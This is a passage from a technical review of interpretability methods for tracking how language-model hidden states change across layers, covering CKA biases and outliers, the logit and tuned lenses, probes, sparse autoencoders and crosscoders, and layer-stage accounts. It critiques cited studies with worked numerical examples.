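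Gröger and colleagues used this correction to re-examine the claim that AI models converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. After correction, most of the growth in CKA disappeared, but the growth in neighbor overlap remained. The expected chance level of neighbor overlap is only $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA. They argue that this could happen because Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the chance level of that maximum rises with effective dimension. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, at mid-depth or at the end, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They also point out that neighbor overlap falls in larger samples if $k$ stays fixed, because the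 nearest ten inputs out of 100,000 are much closer together than the nearest ten out of 1,000.

For neighboring layers of one model, shuffling removes the sample-size bias but only tests whether the layers are related at all, which the residual connection already guarantees. Measuring what training added still requires comparison with an untrained copy of the model or a control with matched updates.

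### When a few inputs decide the score

Debiasing doesn't protect CKA from outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of the inputs move together, farther and farther in one direction, while the rest stay where they are. If a fraction $f$ stays, CKA between the old and new arrangements approaches

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

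where $m$ is the average of the inputs that stay, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the centered states, and $D$ is the effective dimension. The direction makes no difference. Moving a single input away from all the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it, so the formula also covers one outlier. Among 10,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 100, moving one typical input far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001. In the four-point example, sliding (1, 0) outward along its axis lowers CKA toward 0.47, while every point's cosine with its old position stays at 1.

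A few outliers could therefore explain Cheng's CKA of 0.038 between layers 16 and 17 of Qwen3-4B. Using too few inputs could not explain such a low score, because it biases CKA upward.

Davari and colleagues also shifted a trained network's states for one class of images in a direction that didn't bring them closer to the boundaries between classes. CKA between the old and new states fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier still sorted both with over 90 percent accuracy. They then retrained the network to produce CKA heatmaps of their choosing, including one that resembled a Christmas tree, with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 85.9 percent before retraining, 85.5 percent after they made all layers look alike, and 85.4 percent after they made them look as different as possible. Retraining made the layers look alike by shifting part of a single class far away from everything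 else.

These heatmaps came from training aimed at changing CKA, so they don't show that ordinary training produces misleading heatmaps. Davari and colleagues say that the problematic changes may never occur in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together.

But ordinary training can produce a similar effect. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large residual image networks whose heatmaps had a bright block. A small group of images had far longer activation vectors than the rest, and these vectors pointed in similar directions. These images dominated the first principal component in every layer of the block. When one component dominates both layers, CKA is close to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Because the same images dominate that component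 throughout the block, CKA stays near 1 however the representations of the other images change.

The dominant images had little in common except simple features such as background color, which was blue in one training run and white in another run of the same design. Leaving the most dominant 10 percent out of the analysis removed the block in all three runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, and in one run 1 percent was enough. They also trained networks without the block, with no loss in performance on new images.

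Massive activations could have the same effect in a language model if the analysis includes the tokens that carry them. A researcher can check by recomputing the heatmap without the inputs that have the longest centered states.

A few directions also shape CKA in language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) compared each layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with its neighbors, using the last token of each input. CKA dipped at the same depths on five datasets. The first principal component barely changed from layer to layer, and the dips mostly followed changes in the second and third.

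Unlike the background colors, these components affected what the model wrote. When Liu and colleagues removed the top three components at a layer where CKA dipped, the model assessed each answer option instead of answering directly. Removing the top three at layers 6 and 20 didn't change the final answers. CKA therefore can't be used to tell whether a dominant component is important or trivial.

### The ReSi benchmark

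In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures, using cases where they had independent reasons to expect networks or layers to be similar. Two of the six tests check whether differences in similarity match differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate networks trained on different labels, with different misleading shortcuts, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether a measure rates layers as less similar the farther apart they are.

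No measure did best for every kind of network. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even for language models, its results were uneven. For BERT on a movie-review task, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in the models' predicted probabilities, but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. It also scored lower than the neighbor-based measures at separating models trained with different shortcuts (0.38 against 0.64). Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models.

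The test closest to layer-to-layer stability is also the easiest to pass on a residual network. CKA's similarity ranking of BERT's layers matched their distance apart with a correlation of 0.96. But a measure would also pass if the layers added unrelated updates of equal size, since $(j+1)/(k+1)$ always falls as the layers move apart. A measure can therefore do well on this test without detecting anything the layers compute. The other five tests compare separately trained models at their last hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about whether a measure can detect a meaningful change between neighboring layers.

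## Following what the model would predict at each layer

Cosine similarity and CKA measure how much hidden states change, but not whether the change affects the model's output. Researchers therefore also compare the content of the states by converting each state into a prediction, training classifiers to extract particular facts from it, or splitting it into features.

### How a tiny update can change the prediction

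After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the normalized state with one output vector per token. The results are scores called logits, and the token with the highest logit is the top prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Which of two tokens A and B ranks higher depends only on the state's component along the difference between their output vectors:

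$$h\cdot w_A - h\cdot w_B = h\cdot(w_A - w_B)$$

Suppose a model has only two tokens, with output vectors $w_A = (0, 4, 0)$ and $w_B = (0, -4, 0)$. Leaving out normalization, three states give these predictions:

| State | Logits of A and B | Probability of A | Cosine with the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.5, 0) | 2 and −2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| (10, −0.5, 0) | −2 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| (10, 0.5, 30) | 2 and −2 | 0.98 | 0.32 |

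An update a tenth as long as the first state flips the prediction from A to B, even though the cosine similarity between the states before and after it stays above 0.99. An update three times as long as the state does not change the prediction, because neither output vector has a component in the update's direction. Normalization would change the probabilities but not the top prediction, since it multiplies both logits by the same positive number.

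### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state. It takes the hidden state after layer $\ell$, applies the final normalization, multiplies by the matrix $W_U$ of output vectors and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer, the prediction computed from the internal state must match the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this for every prompt. The check would catch the error of normalizing a state that the software library has already normalized.

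That paper studies why models sometimes write a word that the prompt tells them to avoid. In a 28-layer model, the word's probability stayed near zero through the first 22 layers. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when the model wrote it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens on character-counting tasks to find where a model suppresses the correct answer.

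The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, because it assumes that a state is already in the format the output layer expects (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that in early layers the lens mostly returned tokens outside the thousand most frequent, and gave common tokens far less probability than the models' final outputs did. An early change in the lens's prediction may therefore reflect a change in the state's format.

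*PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, from a 2023 paper by Belrose and colleagues, learns a correction for each layer. Researchers run the model on ordinary text and train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ so that the corrected state gives probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones:

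$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. The correction makes early layers easier to read, but it can also add information that the state lacks. For example, if a state contained no information about the next token, the best possible lens would return each token's average frequency, and its top prediction would always be a very common token.

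Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80 percent of these early predictions. The researchers describe this as guessing and then refining. But the same pattern could arise if early states contain little information about the next token and the lens defaults to frequent tokens.

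They tested whether the lens's training loss favors frequent tokens. After they cut the weight of the token "the" by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is good evidence against a bias from the loss, but it doesn't show whether the model is making a guess or hasn't gathered enough context.

A separate experiment supports the tuned lens in later layers. Gupta and colleagues took a hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens located this transition well in three of the four models but failed in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked among the top predictions although it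 wasn't an option.

### What probes can read

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a chosen property, such as an intermediate result or whether the answer will be correct. Researchers record states with known labels, train a separate probe for each layer, and measure its accuracy on new inputs. A probe can find information that has not yet affected the next-token prediction.

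Such information seems to build up in the middle of the network. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) cites several studies in which probes improve over the early and middle layers. It also applies the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and finds very little progress toward the final prediction in those layers. Layers can therefore be doing useful work even when the prediction is stable.

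*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares the timing directly in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using prompts that call for a particular emotion. Steering (adding a vector to the state to change the output) worked best at layer 19. A probe for the emotion reached 95 percent of its peak accuracy at layer 20, but the emotion word typically didn't enter the logit lens's top 50 tokens until layer 23, so the logit lens alone would have detected the emotion three layers later than the probe did.

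Probes can detect information that the model never uses. Their accuracy can stay high just because information is copied from layer to layer. A stricter test is to train the probe at one layer and apply it unchanged at later ones. If it still works, the information has stayed in the same direction, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

A probe can even succeed on an untrained network. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, trained a probe to predict how many of a model's top-ranked tokens had already settled. Its accuracy was 91 percent on GPT-2 XL, where chance was 20 percent, and 86 percent on a copy with random weights, where chance was 33 percent. Probe results therefore need to be compared with an untrained baseline, just as similarity scores do.

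### Which features persist

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into features without requiring the researcher to choose a property in advance. It computes a list of feature activations $z$ and uses them to rebuild the state:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak activations to zero. The list is much longer than the state. For example, a widely used set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features per layer for states with 2,304 coordinates. Training keeps most of the list's entries at zero for any one token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers name the feature by looking at the text that activates it.

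Autoencoders trained separately on two layers list their features in unrelated orders, so researchers have to match them. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired every feature at one layer of Gemma 2 with exactly one at the next. They chose the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the autoencoders' weights, after scaling the weights to account for growth in the hidden states. A language model then compared the descriptions of paired features. It rated almost none as having the same meaning in the earliest layers, but the share rose after layer 10. The researchers attribute the low early share mainly to the autoencoders at those layers, which differ widely in how many features they activate.

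One-to-one matching has to pair every feature, even those with no good partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two matching procedures can produce mostly the same pairs even though far fewer of the paired features are strongly aligned.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) let several features share a partner. They compare each feature in a layer's output with features in the layer's input, its attention output and its MLP output. If the feature resembles only a feature in the input, the residual connection probably carried it over. If it resembles only a feature in the attention or MLP output, it is probably new. If it resembles features in both the input and one of those outputs, the layer probably modified an existing feature. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers,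 fewer new features appeared after layer 18. Switching off a feature's closest predecessor deactivated the feature much more reliably than switching off one chosen at random from the five closest.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report how many features have a close match at the next layer, meaning one with a cosine of at least 0.3:

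| Model | Layer 0 to 1 | Layer 1 to 2 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 84% | 60–70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 48% | Over 95% |

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient because it allows two directions to be 73 degrees apart, and random pairs of features already have an average cosine of about 0.1. Each feature gets the best match among thousands of candidates, so the threshold should be compared with the best match for an unrelated feature rather than with the 0.1 average. Some matches are clearly meaningful, though. For the most persistent pairs in GPT-2, the two features' descriptions had a similarity of 0.68, against 0.16 in the comparison group.

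Cho and colleagues also measured how much the 50 main directions of neighboring layers' features overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. From layer 5 onward, the overlap averaged 0.92 in GPT-2 and 0.51 in Gemma. By this measure, Gemma's later layers look less stable than GPT-2's, although they look more stable when one counts matches.

Separately trained autoencoders don't always show features persisting across layers. In two Transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2 to 3 percent of features matched a feature at the adjacent layer. The models may use different features at each layer, or the autoencoders may have split similar states in different ways.

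### One set of features for many layers

Training a single autoencoder on the states from every layer avoids the matching problem. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* found that, over a large sample of tokens, features were often active at several layers, especially in larger models. But an autoencoder given two nearly identical states returns nearly identical features, so the architecture alone produces some of this persistence, just as it produces some of the cosine similarity between layers.

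A crosscoder instead reads a token's states at all layers together. It produces one list of features and rebuilds each layer from that list:

$$z = S\Big(\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^\top h_\ell + b\Big)\Big) \qquad \hat h_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell$$

The function $S$ keeps only the strongest activations, and each layer has its own weights, $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$. Researchers often treat the length of a feature's vector in $D_\ell$ as a sign of how strongly the feature is present at that layer.

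In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation on eight layers of Pythia-410M. They scored how evenly each feature is spread across the layers, from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). The average score based on the vector lengths was above 7. They then removed one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input and measured how much each feature's activation changed. The average score based on these changes was only about 2.

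They conclude that most crosscoder features depend on one or two layers. This is true of the crosscoder, but the model's own features may last longer. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, the crosscoder can read it from any one of them and doesn't need the others. To address this, Demou and colleagues linked the weights of different layers and hid random layers during training, which roughly doubled the second score. The retrained crosscoder could evidently use information from more layers, so some of that information was probably there all along. In Gemma 2 2B, the changes also raised the number of features that a language model judged to have a clear meaning from 405 to 3,319.

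Cross-layer transcoders are another option. They use features from earlier layers to help explain each MLP's output, which lets researchers separate new features from those carried forward. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that they take a lot of compute to train.

### When the top prediction stops changing

A saturation event occurs when the top prediction reaches its final value before the last layer and no longer changes. If $g(h_\ell)$ is the logit lens's top token at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the saturation layer is

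$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : g(h_m) = g(h_L)\ \text{for every } m \geq \ell\}$$

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem that connects saturation to similarity. If a state's cosine similarity with the last state rises from layer to layer, the predicted probability of the correct class rises too. The theorem assumes that the last-layer states of each class have collapsed to one point, that these points are equally far from each other and as far apart as possible, and that each lines up with its class's output vector. A language model can't meet these conditions for its whole vocabulary, because tens of thousands of points can't all be equally far apart in a few thousand dimensions. A rising probability also doesn't guarantee saturation, because another token can still overtake the correct one until the correct token's probability passes one half.

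Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the definition to lower-ranked tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the first-ranked token tended to settle first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth. They propose that the model treats each rank as a separate task and completes one before starting the next. However, the order also appeared in an untrained GPT-2 XL, up to the fourth token.

The baseline suggests a simpler explanation for why higher ranks settle earlier. As the state vector's norm grows, each update changes the ranking less, so the tokens with the largest gaps between their logits settle first. If the logits follow a normal distribution over a large vocabulary, the expected gap between ranks $k$ and $k+1$ is about $1/k$ of the gap between the first two. The same order should therefore appear even with random weights.

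They also inserted the state from one token's saturation layer into the processing of another token with the same final prediction. The top prediction then usually settled immediately, which they interpret as flipping a switch. But the inserted state already ranked the right token first, so the same result could occur without a switch.

Similarity between neighboring layers is a poor signal that a prediction has settled. Lioubashevski and colleagues compared rules for stopping GPT-2 XL early, each at its most accurate setting. Stopping when the cosine similarity between neighboring states was high enough gave 37.5 percent accuracy at predicting the next word and a speedup of 1.003x. Using their probe for settled tokens gave 40.0 percent accuracy and a speedup of 1.185x.

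### Finished, easy or wrong

After the top prediction settles, the remaining layers can still change the probabilities and the ranking of other tokens, which matters when the model samples its output instead of always choosing the top token. When GPT-2 XL's top prediction was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent of the time if it settled only at the last layer.

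When a prediction settles early, it is often because the token is easy to predict. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Part of this difference may come from the tuned lens's bias toward common tokens in early layers. If the lens returns "the" by default in those layers, it will be correct early whenever the model's final prediction is "the".

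Facts that span several tokens provide a better test, because their later tokens aren't necessarily common words. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. The first token may therefore settle late because predicting it involves selecting the whole answer.

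The layer at which a model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question hardly depends on the question's content. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to rank the option letters in four models, with 100 questions from each of four datasets. They looked for the layer where the average rank of the eventual answer improved most. In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 of 36 on every dataset, from commonsense questions to graduate-level science. In Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 18 of 32 on three datasets and layer 23 on the fourth.

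Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret this layer as the point where the model commits to an answer. But the model may have chosen earlier and only convert its choice into a letter at this layer. The logit lens would miss a choice stored in another form, and they acknowledge that they tracked only the standard option labels. Probing earlier layers for the chosen option could distinguish the two explanations.

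How firmly Qwen3-4B had settled on an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. On the graduate-level questions, the option it finally chose already had an average rank of 1.05 at layer 25, where 1 is the top, but only 41 percent of its final answers were correct. On the commonsense questions, the average rank was almost the same, at 1.01, and 86 percent were correct.

In open-ended recall, wrong answers may nevertheless settle differently from correct ones. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer needed more layers than a single-token answer when the model recalled a fact correctly, but not when it recalled one incorrectly. They suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. But the correct and incorrect answers came from different questions, so the facts themselves could also explain the difference.

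## Reading the depth profile of a trained model

A depth profile plots a measure against layer number. In trained models the plot often bends or jumps at particular depths, and researchers use these changes to divide the network into stages.

### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten random GSM8K problems. Four measures change near the middle of the network. One of them, KL divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they match.

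| Measure | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update size | Fairly constant | Much smaller, except in the last few layers |
| Cosine between update and state | Near zero at the first layer, then positive for a while, then mostly negative | Mostly positive |
| KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction | High | Falls |
| Overlap between their top five tokens | Low | Rises sharply |

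They conclude that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the prediction of the next token. The transition also appears at about the same depth in their layer-skipping experiments.

The four measures provide less evidence than four independent ones would. The last two both summarize the logit lens. The first two are linked because the cosine between the update and the state affects the state's length, and the relative update size is measured against that length. Suppose each update is 30 percent as long as the state. If its cosine with the state is −0.15, the new state is as long as the old one, so the relative update size can stay at 0.3 indefinitely. If the cosine then switches to +0.15 and the updates keep their length, the state grows and the relative update size falls to 0.17 within ten layers. The change of sign could therefore explain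 part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a longer state would shrink the relative contributions of attention and the MLP by the same factor, and the drop was especially large for attention.

The negative cosines may come from a large component shared by all states, rather than from layers erasing information about the problem. If the layers gradually subtract from that component, the updates will point against the state whatever the problem is. Repeating the measurement with centered states would show how negative the cosines are without the shared component.

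Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Updates in the outer layers tended to reinforce the state, while those in the middle were more often at right angles to it or against it. The change of sign therefore occurs in more than one model. Both groups measured it on grade-school math, but neither profile shows that it is related to arithmetic.

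Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model goes through the same sequence more slowly. They trained linear maps to predict the states at every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those at every layer of the 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. But they scored each match by the prediction error relative to the length of the whole state. If the larger model computed an extra intermediate result and stored it in a component a tenth as long as the state, failing to predict that component entirely would add an error of only about 0.1.

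### Rising similarity in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the internal state at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages before every attention and MLP sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, for 64 recordings per passage. The cosine similarity between successive states rose with depth, and attention changed the state less than the MLPs did. The updates also got longer, most steeply in the last third of the network. Successive states can become more similar while the updates get longer only if the states themselves lengthen even faster.

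They also correlated each of the 4,096 coordinates with itself at successive recordings, across the passages. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and increased from there. Fernando and Guitchounts find this continuity surprising because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in the architecture. But each update is added to a coordinate's existing value, whatever the coordinate represents. If the update is uncorrelated with that value and has a standard deviation three quarters as large, the correlation between the old and new values is 0.8.

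Two of their other results are harder to interpret. Mutual information, which measures how much one value reveals about another, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. They interpret the drop as a sign of a fundamental transformation. But for normally distributed values, mutual information rises with correlation, from 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.16 at 0.95. Their printed formula adds up probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers. Such a sum shrinks as activations spread out, so the drop may reflect the growing size of the activations.

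The other result is an average of 10.74 rotations over the network, which they found by plotting each coordinate's value against its gradient, meaning how fast it was changing with depth. They compare these paths to unstable periodic orbits, but any value that goes up and down traces clockwise loops on such a plot, because a point moves right when its gradient is positive and left when it is negative. A random walk with 64 recordings would make about 11 rotations, if the gradient is the average of the changes before and after each point. The shuffled control averaged about zero, probably because it moved each value together with its original gradient, so the gradient no longer matched how the value changed from one point to the next.

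Copying alone can't explain the recovery in Fernando and Guitchounts's perturbation experiment. Their full paper reports it at layers 7, 15 and 23 but not at layer 0. A shorter conference version reports a pull back toward the starting point at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers. Layer 7 is the only layer where the two versions clearly match. The experiment used a single sentence and replaced the state with a reconstruction from two principal components, which discards nearly everything specific to the input. The results suggest that some layers counteract a displacement, but they don't reliably show which ones.

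### How many stages there are

Lad and colleagues proposed an influential account of the stages in 2024, based on 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

1. In detokenization, the first layers combine pieces of words and names into larger units. Attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and in Pythia 2.8B one early head carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.
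2. In feature engineering, the model works out properties such as which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses. Probes for word meaning are most accurate in the middle layers.
3. In prediction ensembling, which starts around the midpoint, many neurons raise the probability of particular tokens. These neurons are most common at about 85 percent of the model's depth.
4. In residual sharpening, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them, and the MLP outputs get longer.

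The evidence for the last two stages comes partly from the model's weights. Lad and colleagues classified neurons by multiplying their output weights by every token's output vector and checking whether each neuron strongly favors or suppresses a few tokens. Copying from layer to layer can't produce that pattern. The longer MLP outputs are also consistent with the larger updates that Csordás and colleagues found in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

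The evidence for detokenization is less specific. Csordás and colleagues point out that when attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth, attention may be reaching further back or spreading over more tokens. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the stage boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average.

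They also found blocks in debiased CKA heatmaps of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, which they interpret as groups of layers doing similar work. Later studies used CKA and other measures to locate boundaries in other models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) looked for a middle region by combining CKA with four measures of how the states relate to the vocabulary. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) applied CKA to a 12-layer masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens over several rounds. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recorded states at the token just before the answer, using 1,200 math problems built from 75 templates, all of which its model solved correctly. It then looked for layers where similarity dropped by at least 0.025.

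| Source | Model | Where the profile changes |
|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Near the middle |
| Lad and colleagues | 16 models from five families | Gradually, with predictions forming from about the middle |
| *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* | Llama-3.1-8B | Around layer 4, then again near the end |
| *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* | Llama-3.3-70B | Around layer 34 |
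| *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* | 12-layer masked diffusion model | Between layers 5 and 6 |
| *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* | Language model solving word problems | Layers 22, 36, 40 and 80 |

These studies broadly agree that early layers collect local context, middle layers hold more abstract information, and late layers turn it into a prediction. They don't agree on the number of stages, which would be difficult because a drop in similarity between problems, a block in CKA and a change in the logit lens can occur at different layers.

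The boundaries also do not consistently fall at the same relative depth. The middle region begins about an eighth of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but more than 40 percent of the way through Llama-3.3-70B. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deeper models simply stretch the same sequence. However, the evidence for that idea comes from linear maps between two Qwen models, so a direct test would apply both linear maps and CKA to the same pair of models.

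The diffusion model has the sharpest boundary. CKA is 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, falls to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and averages 0.998 within layers 6 to 12. This boundary is also the most suspicious, because one very large component that appears at layer 6 and persists would produce the same numbers. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* takes the high similarity within layers 6 to 12 as support for replacing them with one shared block, but that inference requires checking that the high score doesn't depend on a few directions or tokens.

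*A Four-Stage Decomposition* has better evidence that its boundaries reflect content, because it trained separate probes to detect what the states contain. The probes and the drops in similarity both placed boundaries at layers 22, 40 and 80. By layer 22, the state represented an abstract scheme of the operations instead of the surface wording. At layer 40, the states for problems from the same template became less alike, which the paper attributes to the model incorporating each problem's specific numbers. The analysis included only problems the model solved, so it doesn't show whether the same boundaries appear when the model fails.

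### Abstract rules in the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether middle layers represent rules independently of the words that express them. They built sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the pattern ABBA but share no words. They used CKA to compare how a layer arranges the sequences from one vocabulary with how it arranges the matching sequences from the other. The two arrangements were most alike in the middle layers.

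In a second test, they trained a classifier on one vocabulary to identify the pattern from a layer's update, which is what the layer adds to the state, and tested it on the other vocabulary. This also worked best in the middle layers, where a classifier trained to identify the visible word did worse. So the middle layers write information about the pattern that carries over to new words. The word classifier's worse performance doesn't show that the model discards the word's identity, because the residual connection can carry it along without any layer writing it again.

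Multilingual questions give a similar result. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* compared, at each layer, the states for the same question asked in different languages. Their similarity rose to a plateau in the middle layers and declined toward the end, as one would expect if the middle states depend less on wording and the last ones are used to predict a word in a specific language.

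Zhang and colleagues also scored attention heads by how they interact during generation. They reduced each head's output vector to its length at every generated token, then estimated how much information pairs of heads carry jointly and how much they carry redundantly. The heads with the most joint information clustered in the middle layers, and removing them did more damage than removing others. The scores come from only ten GSM8K questions, and they miss changes in a head's output vector that don't affect its length. When the researchers scored the MLPs alone, the peak moved later, so the exact location of the middle stage depends on which components they score. They report the same qualitative pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families.

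These results suggest that a stretch of similar layers isn't idle, since even a small update can carry an abstract feature. But recognizing ABBA requires only noticing which words repeat, perhaps by comparing each word with the earlier ones. The model doesn't need a chain of intermediate results to do this, so the experiment is stronger evidence for abstraction in the middle layers than for multi-step reasoning there.

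### One plateau for mathematics and philosophy

One researcher published a comparison on his blog of CKA maps for Qwen3.6-27B answering math and philosophy questions. He ran the 64-layer model on 100 GSM8K problems and 100 philosophy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. For each question, he calculated CKA between every pair of layers over the tokens of the generated answer, then averaged the maps for each subject.

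Both maps have an early block of about 17 layers, a wide plateau from roughly layer 17 to layer 55, and a short block at the end. Their scores have a correlation above 0.97. Automatic clustering of the mathematics map put the middle block, which the researcher calls a reasoning module, at layers 19 to 49. Judging by eye therefore puts the plateau's upper edge six layers higher than clustering does on the same data.

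The close match between subjects doesn't favor the reasoning interpretation, because both maps come from the same weights and residual connections. If every layer added an unrelated update of equal size, the maps for any two subjects would be identical, with a correlation of 1. Both maps also have unusual stripes near layers 18 and 56, which the researcher attributes to the architecture. *The Geometry of Thought* similarly found a back-and-forth movement in generation trajectories that hardly varied with subject or model size, and interpreted it as a property of Transformers rather than of the tasks.

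Wide blocks can appear even in a network that has learned nothing. If the updates are unrelated and equal in size, and a new block starts whenever the CKA with the current block's first state would fall below 0.5, the blocks cover the states after 0–1, 2–5, 6–13, 14–29 and 30–61 updates. Each block is twice as wide as the one before. This baseline doesn't explain why the plateau in Qwen3.6-27B ends several layers before the output, so the late boundary is more informative than the plateau's width.

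The researcher's CKA calculation may also have made the plateau brighter. He used the standard version within each answer, which is biased upward when samples are small. With 300 tokens and variation spread evenly over all 5,120 coordinates, two unrelated layers would score about 0.94. The bias is smaller for real states, but averaging over 100 questions does not remove it.

A mathematics question and a philosophy question may also both require reasoning, so comparing them can't show that the plateau is specific to reasoning. That would require comparison with an easy task that has answers of similar length, such as copying a passage. If the plateau looks the same during copying, it reflects how the model processes text in general and isn't evidence of reasoning, though reasoning could still take place within it. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*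 (2026) also lacks this kind of control. It reports smooth change across layers in LLaDA-8B, by both cosine and CKA, but all three tasks it compares involve arithmetic.

### How the profile develops during training

Training can make distant layers less similar. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained four versions of a 14-layer model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of English text. One version started from random weights. The other three first learned from about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data: bracket-matching languages, procedures such as sorting, or formal logic. The logic version received premises, the steps derived so far and a goal, and had to produce the next step. Before training these three models on English, the researchers kept their layers but replaced the embeddings and the output layer.

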